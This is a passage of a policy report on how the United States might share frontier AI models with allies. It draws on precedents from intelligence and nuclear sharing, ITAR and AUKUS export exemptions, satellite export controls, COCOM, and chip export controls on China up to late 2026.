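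Later events suggest that earlier sharing could have made the British nuclear programme less separate without ending it. In 1949 the two governments discussed a plan to do most production in the United States and supply Britain with some American-made bombs. Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 helped end those talks. After gaining access to American designs in 1958, Britain kept its own weapons but based its next warheads partly on those designs, and it soon bought American missiles for its submarines.

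Britain would very probably have wanted its own bomb whatever Congress did, but exclusion made its programme more expensive and more independent than it needed to be. Britain had unusual ambitions and a head start, so its example is a poor guide to what, say, Norway would do about frontier AI. The terms on which Britain regained access in 1958 may be more useful, because it first had to show that it could manage without American secrets. If Washington shared frontier AI only with allies that had built comparable models, it would give allies a reason to build them.

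### What made the sharing last

The table compares the rules for signals intelligence and nuclear weapons with what an ally could count on from a frontier developer in 2026.

| | Signals intelligence | Nuclear weapon information since 1958 | Frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the secret | Governments | Governments | The developer |
| What an ally gets by default | Nearly everything | What the sender judges necessary and safe | Whatever the developer offers |
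| Who may see it | Vetted people on government lists | Vetted people, in categories the sender can set | Staff and customers the developer accepts |
| How access can end | On notice, under the 1945 draft | With a year's notice, at fixed dates | Without warning, as in June 2026 |

It helped that few governments were involved. UKUSA began with two, and the nuclear agreement still has two. Byman cites the scholar Jennifer Sims, who argues that the least trusted member of a group generally sets the quality of what everyone shares. Byman also recommends that Washington relax some security requirements for allies and accept that violations will happen while they improve. This approach is sensible for a report that will be out of date in a week, but much riskier for model weights, because a theft cannot be undone. Sims's point also supports Thurnherr's advice to keep unreleased models out of the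 ten-member network of AI institutes.

Allies have less to offer the United States in AI than Britain had in intelligence and nuclear weapons. Britain brought intercepts and listening posts to UKUSA, and by 1958 it had its own hydrogen bomb. Few allies have a frontier model to offer in return, but Britain's AISI can offer skilled testing backed by British intelligence. An ally that can't test models itself has little to trade apart from chips, energy or money.

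AI developers would find this vetting difficult but not impossible to copy. The 1946 Act required the FBI to investigate a person's character, associations and loyalty before that person could see restricted data. AI developers employ large numbers of foreign citizens, and many might fail such a check or refuse to take it. But a multinational staff does not rule out vetting. Los Alamos depended on refugees from Europe, and officials there judged people individually. Vetting failed with Fuchs because nobody followed up on what was already on file about him. A developer could start by vetting only the few dozen people who handle model weights or work with allied testers.

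Government ownership is the hardest condition to reproduce. The US government owned the uranium it promised Britain in 1958. It doesn't own Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so it can block a transfer to an ally but can't readily promise one. Even its own agencies are customers, and in June 2026 parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta 2026). Unlike a signals agency, a developer also has commercial reasons to withhold information, since a British tester might one day work for a competitor. The UKUSA rules dealt with commercial interests by keeping the material away from anyone who could profit from it, but an AI company both produces the secret and profits from it.

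Governments have experience of sharing secrets with private firms. The 1961 security agreement that Privacy International obtained has an annex on contractors. The annex normally requires classified material to travel between governments, but it lets the United States pass such material directly to a British-owned firm on American soil if the firm has a security clearance that both countries recognise. Firms controlled by a third country are normally excluded. A similar arrangement could let a cleared team inside an AI developer receive British intelligence about weapons and use it to test a model. This would protect the intelligence that governments supplied, but the developer would still decide whether British testers saw the model, unless a contract or law required it to give them access.

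## Arms export rules and their exemptions for allies

Private companies own most American military technology, as they own frontier models, so the US government has long experience of deciding what a company may share with an ally. It decides mainly under the ITAR, the State Department's arms export rules. The department has tried three times to let companies export to close allies without a licence: first for Canada, then for Britain and Australia by treaty, and since 2024 for the same two countries under AUKUS, the security partnership they announced with the United States in 2021.

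### How the regulations work

The ITAR apply to everything on the US Munitions List, whose 21 categories range from firearms to submarines. In a Federal Register rule, the State Department describes the listed items, other than firearms, as those that give "a critical military or intelligence advantage". The last category lets the department add items that don't fit in the others. No category explicitly includes general-purpose frontier models.

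The list includes some specialised AI. One entry covers electronic systems and software that are specially designed for intelligence work and analyse radio and other signals, so it would include a model built to sort intercepts for a spy agency. The wording on software and analysis comes from a temporary change made in 2015, which the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) extends again, to August 2028.

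The controls cover hardware, technical data and defence services. Technical data is the information needed to design, make, operate or repair a listed item. A defence service is help that an American gives a foreigner with such an item. An American company may need a licence to provide this help even if the ally supplies all the information. One company asked the State Department about advising Australia's defence ministry on intelligence equipment, using only Australian material. The department replied that a classified service of this kind would still need approval, because it wants a say in how foreigners use American expertise.

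An exporter applies for a licence for a single shipment, but for continuing work it needs a technical assistance agreement, which names the partners, the countries and the data they may exchange. After delivery, the recipient still needs US permission to pass the item to anyone else or put it to a new use, and a foreign product containing even one controlled part usually falls under the same rule. The EAR are looser, and for most destinations they do not count American content below 25 per cent of a product's value.

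The ITAR's strict treatment of nationality also limits which employees of allied firms can see controlled data. In 2004 General Motors and General Dynamics agreed to pay $20 million in a case about an armoured-vehicle plant in Ontario, where employees who were also citizens of barred countries had seen such data. Firms in Canada that moved these employees to other work then faced discrimination complaints there. The State Department later let allied employers rely on clearance or screening, much as the EAR do.

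### Canada, and two treaties that few companies used

For decades, US companies could send many defence items to Canada without a licence. By the late 1990s, investigators had found exporters using Canada as a route to buyers elsewhere, and in April 1999 the State Department sharply narrowed the exemption. Canada responded by requiring companies that handle controlled goods to register with the government and screen their staff. In 2001, the United States restored much of the exemption.

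Problems remained after the exemption was restored. *Defense Trade* (2002), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that exporters were applying the exemption inconsistently and that officials had difficulty checking compliance. An official reviews a licensed transfer before it happens, but under an exemption the exporter decides whether the transfer qualifies, and the government finds out about a mistake afterwards, if at all.

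The United States signed defence trade treaties with Britain and Australia in 2007. The British treaty took effect on 13 April 2012, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of the Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2013), and the Australian one followed in 2013. Both let approved companies and agencies exchange many defence items without licences, but only for agreed purposes such as joint military operations and listed projects.

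The treaties' paperwork cancelled much of their benefit. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* describes special requirements for who could receive the goods, how exporters marked them and what records they had to keep. British recipients also had to protect otherwise unclassified material as an official secret. Many sensitive technologies were outside the treaties, so a company might still need licences for part of a project, and one that already had a working licence gained little by switching.

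### The AUKUS exemption

In December 2023 Congress told the State Department to create a broader exemption if Britain and Australia had export controls comparable to American ones, as Mondaq's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense and Sensitive Technology Trade* explains. *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?* (Harris, 2024) reports that the department was not ready to certify this in spring 2024. By then Australia had passed a law making it a crime to give controlled technology to many foreigners inside Australia, or to pass it on abroad, without a permit. Britain created a general licence for trade within AUKUS and pointed to its National Security Act of 2023, which strengthened its laws on protected information. The department certified both countries in August 2024, and the exemption, section 126.7 of the ITAR, took effect on 1 September.

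Suppose companies in Virginia, Bristol and Adelaide are writing unclassified software that helps an armed robotic vehicle recognise targets.

| Step | Before September 2024 | Under the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the partners | The American company applies for an agreement that names both partners | Each foreign partner enrols once as an authorised user |
| Sending the first code | After the State Department approves the agreement and the companies sign it | Once the American company has checked that the software qualifies |
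| Bristol sends Adelaide an improved version | Allowed if the agreement covers it | No US licence |
| A subcontractor in Manchester joins | The companies amend the agreement | The subcontractor enrols, or the companies get a licence |
| An engineer has a second nationality | Clearance, screening or specific approval | Separate nationality rules still apply |
| The partners sell the product to Poland | US permission | US permission |

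eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* gives the main conditions. The transfer must take place within the three countries, and everyone involved must be a registered American exporter, a national government body or an authorised user. Its value must stay below set limits, and the item must not be on the Excluded Technology List. Authorised users accept compliance terms and go through vetting by the governments. Some companies told the State Department that enrolment was slow and burdensome.

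More than 700 British and Australian organisations had enrolled by December 2025, according to the State Department's final rule in the Federal Register (2025). These organisations can use the exemption, but the rule does not include the number of transfers made under it. The department also examined three months of licence requests for the two countries and found that the excluded list would have made about 18 per cent ineligible for the exemption, though this figure counts requests for spare parts and submarine designs equally. The department handled those requests in 16.6 days on average, well within the legal limits of 30 days for work under government agreements and 45 days for the rest.

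The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126* lists the exports that still need a licence within AUKUS, the closest defence partnership between Australia, the UK and the US. They include most missile technology, naval nuclear propulsion, classified signals-intelligence equipment and the know-how for making several kinds of weapon. Design methods for crewed submarines also need a licence, although supplying submarines to Australia is the main purpose of AUKUS. One company objected that the submarine restriction would disrupt the partnership, and the State Department answered that it needed to keep reviewing such transfers individually. According to Robertson (2024), in *House leaders urge White House to share more tech with Australia, UK*, two senior House Republicans had already complained that the remaining restrictions could hinder competition with China.

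The final rule changed the exemption so that British and Australian national government departments qualify without enrolling. It also lets companies supporting the three countries' armed forces overseas move some equipment without a licence, whereas the main exemption applies only within the three countries. Canada already had its own exemption and did not ask for anything in the rule. A commenter proposed including Canada in the new arrangement, but the proposal failed because Congress had named only Britain and Australia.

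Even a full exemption would leave other checks in place. In 2023 a State Department official testified that the great majority of US–Australian defence trade went through government sales, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the department is not changing that process for either ally. The Pentagon separately reviews whether it can release sensitive technology and disclose classified information to foreigners, so a company that doesn't need a licence may still have to wait for the Pentagon. GAO (2026) reports that the Pentagon had completed 26 of 33 planned reforms to those reviews by May 2026.

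More allies may soon get partial relief. On 3 December 2026 the State Department's Fleet White said he hoped to move ahead within about a month on a general licence that would approve some transfers to trusted partners in advance. *US hopes to move soon on defense licensing mechanism for partners* (Brunnstrom, 2026) reports that the licence would cover lower-risk items and could include South Korea. The department has also proposed cutting its review period for export licences from 60 days to 50, according to The Korea Daily's *ITAR general license* (2026). The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, would go further and give allies different levels of exemption depending on what they offer in return. That would suit countries with factories and shipyards better than those that only need the technology.

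### What AUKUS has shared in AI

AUKUS's second programme, Pillar II, covers advanced technologies including AI. The AI work it has made public concerns small military models. In April 2023, the three countries operated drones and ground vehicles together at Upavon in southern England to detect and track military targets. They retrained the models while the drones were flying and exchanged models. A trial in Australia later that year tested robotic vehicles against jamming and other interference.

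In December 2023 the three defence ministers announced that they would put the same AI algorithms on P-8A maritime patrol aircraft. The algorithms process sound from each country's sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines, so an aircraft from one country can use data that another has collected.

Allies exchanged working models at Upavon, which would have required a licence under the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. But these models did narrow jobs for armed forces that already shared equipment and missions, and nothing in the announcements involves giving an ally the weights of a commercial frontier model. The trials took place before the exemption existed, so the governments could arrange this kind of sharing without it, and the exemption mostly makes it easier for companies to join in.

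### Commercial satellites

Satellites provide the best-known warning about applying arms controls to a commercial technology. In February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after launch. Engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American company, helped review the failure, and a congressional committee later concluded that American companies had passed on information that could improve Chinese missiles. Congress moved commercial satellites and their parts from Commerce Department control to the munitions list, effective March 1999. The change was a response to China, but it also made French and Canadian buyers subject to the ITAR.

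American companies' share of the commercial satellite market then fell from 83 per cent in 1999 to 50 per cent in 2008, by one widely cited count. Industry figures, which measure share of satellite-making revenue instead, show a drop from about 63 per cent in the years just before the change to a little over 40 per cent in the years after it.

European manufacturers took advantage of the rules. The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, advertised a communications satellite as free of ITAR parts, so customers could launch it on cheaper Chinese rockets. Several were launched this way, including Apstar 6 in 2005 and Chinasat 6B in 2007. Alcatel's market share roughly doubled between 1998 and 2004, to about 20 per cent. A $3 billion Canadian programme to modernise frigates also deliberately kept American technology out of key areas, according to Defense Industry Daily's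 *USA Moves to Improve Arms Export Regulation Process*.

The controls probably explain only part of the American decline. The late 1990s were an unusually good time for American manufacturers, who built most of the satellites for two large telephone networks, Iridium and Globalstar. Iridium filed for bankruptcy in 1999, and demand for new satellites collapsed soon afterwards. European companies were merging into stronger competitors with government support. Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, had expensive faults in one of its main designs. The market was also small enough that a few contracts could change a company's share of it by several percentage points in a year.

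Exchange rates are a weaker explanation. The strong dollar of 2000 and 2001 made American satellites expensive, but the dollar then fell for several years and their market share did not return to its old level.

In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, space companies attributed between $988 million and $2 billion in lost sales from 2009 to 2012 to export controls. The companies had an interest in reporting a high figure, and even the top of the range is only half a billion dollars a year, when satellite makers worldwide were earning more than $10 billion. However, the survey missed customers who never approached an American supplier, and losses may have been worse in the early 2000s. The controls clearly cost American companies business, but this evidence doesn't justify blaming them for the whole 20 or 30 points.

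The satellites that Thales Alenia advertised as "ITAR-free" contained American parts exported without the required licences. In 2013 the American electronics company Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million for exporting these and other parts. The French company stopped offering the product. Removing every American component had proved difficult even for a large European manufacturer with a strong reason to do it.

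In January 2013, Congress allowed the president to move satellites off the munitions list, and most returned to Commerce control in 2014. The ban on sending them to China remained. The controls had kept American satellites off Chinese rockets, which denied China income and technical contact. A rule that treated allied customers differently from China could have done much the same in 1999, at a lower cost to American companies.

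### An exemption for frontier models

An AI exemption would fit more naturally in the EAR, since Commerce has been the department restricting frontier models. GAO's *Country-Based Export License Exemptions* describes an exemption that Commerce has had since 2011, which covers many sensitive goods and 36 destinations that Commerce considers low-risk. In April 2024 Commerce also removed most of its remaining licence requirements for Britain and Australia. Neither measure protected British and Australian users in June 2026, because Lutnick's letter imposed a new requirement for every destination. To be of much use, an AI exemption would have to exempt authorised users from such letters unless Commerce makes a separate finding against them.

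The list of users is the most useful part of the AUKUS scheme to copy. With a similar list for frontier AI, allied organisations could enrol before any emergency, so a developer facing a deadline like Anthropic's in June would already know which accounts to keep open. A provision like the AUKUS one for national government departments would have covered AISI automatically.

The list would have to cover users and types of access, and apply to new models as they appear. Negotiating an exemption for each model would be pointless, because the AUKUS exemption took three years from the pact's announcement to become usable, and frontier models lose their lead much sooner than that.

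Canada's experience suggests that Washington would also want allies to punish anyone who passed on access or confidential test methods without permission. Checking compliance should be easier than it was with Canada, because the provider of a hosted model can record every request. The AUKUS condition that transfers stay within three countries is harder to copy. A British tester might reach an American model through a data centre in Ireland, so vetting the account makes more sense than tracing the route.

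Drafting an excluded list for AI would be the hardest part. If officials followed the AUKUS pattern of holding back manufacturing know-how, classified equipment and protections against tampering, they would exclude weights, training methods, the details of safeguards and probably any unfiltered model that is good at hacking. Excluding weights would hinder allied testers little, but excluding unfiltered models would deny AISI the access it most needs from developers. A better list would still require a licence for weights and training methods but let vetted government testers use unfiltered models on the developer's machines.

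Moving frontier models to the munitions list would make sharing them with allies harder. The quickest way for the State Department to add them would be to use the list's last category, but the AUKUS exemption would then exclude them by default. Britain and Australia could receive them without a licence only if the department's written decision specifically allowed it.

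## Chip export controls that depend on allied governments

In June 2026 the United States cut the whole world off from two Anthropic models without any other government's help, but it can't cut China off from advanced chips in the same way. American companies design most AI processors, but companies in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea manufacture them or supply the machines and parts. These companies can sell China what American companies aren't allowed to, unless their own governments stop them or the United States finds a way to.

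### Who makes an AI chip

Nvidia designs its processors in California but owns no chip factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes the processors by printing circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive coatings for this printing and most of the machines that apply them. The South Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data.

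| Country | What its companies supply | What brings it under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Machines that print circuit patterns | American parts, and chips inside the machines |
| Japan | Coating, cleaning and etching machines; chemicals | Chips inside the machines, but little for the chemicals |
| Taiwan | Manufacture and packaging of advanced processors | American machines and design software in the factories |
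| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | American machines in the factories |

American companies are strong in other machines, such as those that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, but many of these companies have Japanese competitors. If only the United States stops selling etching machines to China, a Chinese factory can often buy one from Tokyo Electron instead, and the American company loses the sale.

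### How US law reaches a foreign factory

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control goods that have never been in the country. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used it to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extends the rule to many chipmaking machines. A foreign machine of a listed type can fall under US law if its maker used certain American technology or software, if it came from a factory whose main equipment is a product of American technology, or if it contains a part from such a factory.

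That last test is by far the widest. BIS found American tools so common in chip factories that it tells exporters to presume they were used to make any chip. Suppose a Malaysian company designs its own etching machine, with no American staff or patents, and fits it with a controller chip made in Taiwan. Because the Taiwanese factory used American equipment, the Malaysian company may need an American licence to sell the machine to a Chinese chipmaker.

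The 2024 rule applies when the seller knows, or has reason to know, that a machine is going to China or another country under a US arms embargo. A related rule covers sales that involve specially marked companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods. For these sales, BIS also dropped its usual allowance for small amounts of American content, so one American chip in the machine is enough for the controls to apply.

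A Malaysian company has good reason to obey the rule, since it probably buys American parts and could lose them if it were put on the Entity List. The rule works as long as American suppliers are hard to replace, but every use of it gives foreign companies a reason to look for replacements, as Alcatel did with its "ITAR-free" satellite.

### COCOM and its weaker successor

During the Cold War, the United States relied more on agreement with its allies. In 1949 they set up COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep useful technology from the Soviet bloc. The committee met in Paris, had no treaty behind it, and eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Members kept common lists of arms, nuclear goods and civilian goods with military uses, which each enforced under its own law.

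All of COCOM's members had to agree to add an item to its lists, and a member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet Union generally needed the others' consent. The United States could therefore block a French or Japanese sale, but it needed French and Japanese agreement to lengthen the lists.

The unanimity rule in COCOM, the Cold War export control committee, did not protect against exporters who lied. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union large milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials it was exporting a simpler machine, so the other members never had a chance to object. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal informed COCOM of the sale in 1985.

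When the story became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The next year Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market for three years. Japan raised its penalties and hired more licensing staff. Analysts still dispute how much the machines helped, because Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived.

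COCOM closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, including Russia but not China or Taiwan. Members still agree on the lists by consensus, but each decides for itself what to license, with no veto over the others' sales. COCOM's members were all on the same side, whereas Russia can block additions to Wassenaar lists that now restrict what it can buy. This has become a serious problem since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Governments that want new controls on chip technology have therefore adopted them nationally, alongside like-minded countries.

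### From American rules to a coalition

The United States initially acted without its allies when BIS restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, supercomputers and the machines for making advanced chips on 7 October 2022. According to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), BIS had already sent letters to Nvidia and AMD in August limiting their exports. The October rules used the foreign direct product rule to cover AI chips made abroad, and they barred Americans from helping to produce advanced chips in China. They did not stop ASML or Tokyo Electron from selling most of their machines to China.

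Washington reached an unpublished understanding with the Dutch and Japanese governments in January 2023. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands followed in September with controls on some of ASML's older but still advanced machines. The Dutch had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. Neither government named China in its measures. According to *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026), some Japanese policymakers and business leaders feared provoking Beijing and hurting companies that depended on Chinese customers. China gave them grounds for concern three days after the Dutch published their rule, when it announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, would require licences.

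In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring American export licences for two more ASML models that the Dutch did not yet control. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for them, so that ASML would apply to The Hague instead of Washington. An ally that expects the United States to control a product anyway has a reason to legislate first, because it then at least decides on the licences itself.

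BIS's December 2024 rule gave countries an incentive to match US controls. It exempted 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain, from most of the new requirements on chipmaking machines, unless the seller was Chinese-owned. BIS chose these countries because they belonged to groups like Wassenaar and had the legal authority to control the key machines, whether or not they had all already copied its controls. Countries not on the list, such as South Korea and Taiwan, could be exempt from the control on the most advanced machines if they controlled the same machines and judged licence applications the same way.

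The 2024 rule also restricted the sale of high-bandwidth memory to China, and BIS did not exempt any countries from this restriction. This affected South Korea most because two of its companies dominate the market.

Allies' legal powers to impose AI and chip controls vary more than the list of 33 suggests. Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston examined these powers in a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Netherlands, which shares trade policy with the rest of the European Union, imposed its controls under an article of the EU's export regulation that lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. Besides controlling listed goods, American law restricts sales to named companies and what Americans may do abroad. The difference matters because chipmaking machines need constant servicing. An ally whose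 law covers only new machines could stop a delivery, but its engineers could still repair the machines China already has.

### The rules and bills of 2026

The United States loosened its controls on chips while its allies kept theirs on chipmaking machines. In January 2026, BIS (2026) stopped presuming that it would deny licenses to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began reviewing applications case by case. Chatham House reports that the administration also put a 25 per cent tariff on these chips. A Dutch official could fairly ask why Nvidia may sell processors to China if ASML may not sell it the machines for making them. The best answer is that a processor wears out and leaves the buyer dependent on getting another, while a machine helps China build its own chip industry. However, China can use H200s to train models as soon as they arrive.

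Other measures dealt with Chinese companies that use American chips outside China. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operated. Some exporters wondered whether that requirement had lapsed when the administration stopped enforcing the 2025 framework. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it still applied. Data centres that were otherwise following the rules could keep using the chips they already had.

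Chinese companies could still rent chips that others owned. McQue reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) that in Singapore, the data centre company Megaspeed came under suspicion of selling them such access. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close this route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries.

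The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that one of OpenAI's 2023 models took about 25,000 processors to train, though these were older and slower than the H100. The limit is therefore well below what a frontier developer needs. An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several linked data centres, or by taking on the Chinese customer after the chips arrive. Existing suppliers of such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

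By licensing the sale of the chip, BIS also avoided the question of whether using a computer remotely counts as an export, which the June order on Anthropic left open. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives has voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, but BIS did not wait for it to become law.

The November rule also puts pressure on other governments. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion, but exempts American-owned buyers if the exporter files reports. A Singaporean data centre company therefore needs a licence that an American-owned competitor in the same city does not. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or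 further licence rules. BIS (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

Most of the 2025 framework formally ended on the same day. Morrison Foerster notes that the repeal includes 4E091, the export classification for model weights. BIS kept the part of the foreign direct product rule that covers advanced chips worldwide. So by December 2026, the United States had detailed controls on who gets the chips but no longer had a standing export category for the weights of models trained on them.

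The proposed Chip Security Act would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, and in April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a set of other export control bills. The MATCH Act, introduced that spring, bears most directly on allies. It would set allied governments a deadline for matching American controls on chipmaking machines, after which Washington would extend its own rules to their companies. A fixed deadline would strengthen the incentive that led the Dutch to take over ASML's licensing in 2024. It would also replace negotiation with an ultimatum, and an ally that complies under threat may put little effort into enforcement. In early December, Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

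### What the controls have done to China's computing power

China has far less computing power for AI than the United States, partly because of the controls. *Huawei Horinger*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. The site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips and should reach 141,000 in early 2028. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its capacity was about 7 per cent of that of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The comparison covers only single sites, so it can't measure the gap between the two countries. It also uses peak operations per second, which favours Huawei if the software for Chinese chips is as unstable and poorly documented as Epoch AI found.

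Memory is the tightest constraint, so the control that affects South Korea may matter as much as the one on ASML. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories catch up. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Together, these figures put Nvidia's total output at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

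These forecasts assume that the coalition holds. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that three million H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028 or 2029. Measured by peak speed, those chips would equal about 37 sites the size of Horinger. One American licensing decision could therefore undo much of what the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean restrictions have achieved.

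Moonshot's experience shows how a chip shortage affects a developer. The company suspended new subscriptions to Kimi K3 within days of its July 2026 release because it lacked the computing power to meet demand (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). It dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre the week the November rule appeared (The Information, *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the company expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. Moonshot may be overstating the damage to win sympathy or understating it to reassure investors, but it did drop the Indonesian deal.

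DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, has had mixed results with domestic chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reported that using Huawei chips delayed the training of one DeepSeek model, and that most of DeepSeek's user requests still ran on Western hardware. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* reports that by December 2026, Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Answering users is easier than training, which needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks without failing. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

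Chinese developers also got round the controls. Chatham House describes reports of widespread smuggling, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as grey markets. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports allegations that Moonshot used export-controlled Nvidia hardware to develop Kimi K3. Huawei also obtained some chips through Taiwan. In 2024 investigators found that a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, matched one inside a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied supplying Huawei, and TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. As with Toshiba's milling machines, an allied manufacturer held the controlled technology, and officials found out only afterwards.

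It is hard to judge the controls by the quality of Chinese models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year while the United States kept its lead in total computing power. Developers trained some of those models on smuggled or rented Western chips, and some partly on the outputs of American models. Their success shows that the controls leaked, but it is much weaker evidence of what Chinese developers could do if the controls did not leak. The November rule is the first serious attempt to test that.

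### What allied companies lost, and who should pay

Allied toolmakers at first lost less than they had feared. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 36 per cent in 2024, and in spring 2024 Chinese customers provided nearly half of Tokyo Electron's revenue. Chinese factories were stockpiling machines before the next round of controls and buying many older machines that the controls did not cover. ASML estimated in early 2024 that the restrictions would cost it 10 to 15 per cent of its sales to China. Toolmakers' losses may grow once the stockpiling ends and Chinese competitors learn to make the machines that ASML and Tokyo Electron could not sell to China.

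South Korean companies are more exposed because they also own factories in China. Samsung and SK hynix used to have standing American permission to bring equipment into their memory plants there. Introl reports that annual licences have replaced it, so the companies have to plan factories that will run for decades with permission for only one year at a time. Samsung also attributed part of its poor results in mid-2025 to American restrictions on selling AI chips to China.

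Park thinks the United States should acknowledge these uneven costs and offset them, because a coalition whose members lose money at different rates won't last. He points out that allied companies remain deeply tied to the Chinese market, and that reports of disagreement within the Trump administration over selling Nvidia chips to China cast doubt on Washington's own commitment. Allied governments can hardly defend their companies' lost sales at home if American companies may resume selling to China.

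Compensating allied companies for the controls is difficult because their losses are hard to measure. ASML's sales to China grew under the controls, so any loss has to be estimated against the sales it might have made without them. American subsidies for TSMC's and Samsung's new plants in the United States come closest to compensation, but Congress meant them to bring manufacturing home, and a Japanese toolmaker gets at most new customers from them. Predictable rules would cost less than payments and would address part of Park's complaint. Chatham House likewise finds that Washington's policy changes make planning hard for suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

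Graylin and Rosenwasser object to the policy itself, arguing that three years of restrictions forced China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry and probably sped up the loss of the American lead. If so, compensating allies would mean paying them to help create their own competitors. Graylin and Rosenwasser's best evidence is that Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying H200 chips after Washington allowed limited sales, to push demand towards domestic chips.

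That evidence supports arguments both for and against the controls. A government that refuses better foreign chips when it can get them would have built its own industry anyway, and BIS notes that Chinese leaders have sought an independent chip industry for decades. The controls probably brought Chinese chipmakers customers and money sooner than they would otherwise have come. They also denied those chipmakers the machines and memory they needed to use the money well, and Epoch AI's figures suggest that, for chips, this second effect is still much larger than the first. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting lead, so they should accompany sustained investment in American innovation. On that view, the value of Park's compensation depends on how the allies use the time it gains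 them.

China also controls supplies that other countries need. Graylin and Rosenwasser put its share of rare earth refining at about 90 per cent. SemiAnalysis reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the US had earlier let Nvidia resume sales to China in exchange for renewed Chinese shipments of critical materials. Allied manufacturers need the same materials but have less to offer Beijing in return.

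### Why the same leverage is weaker over models

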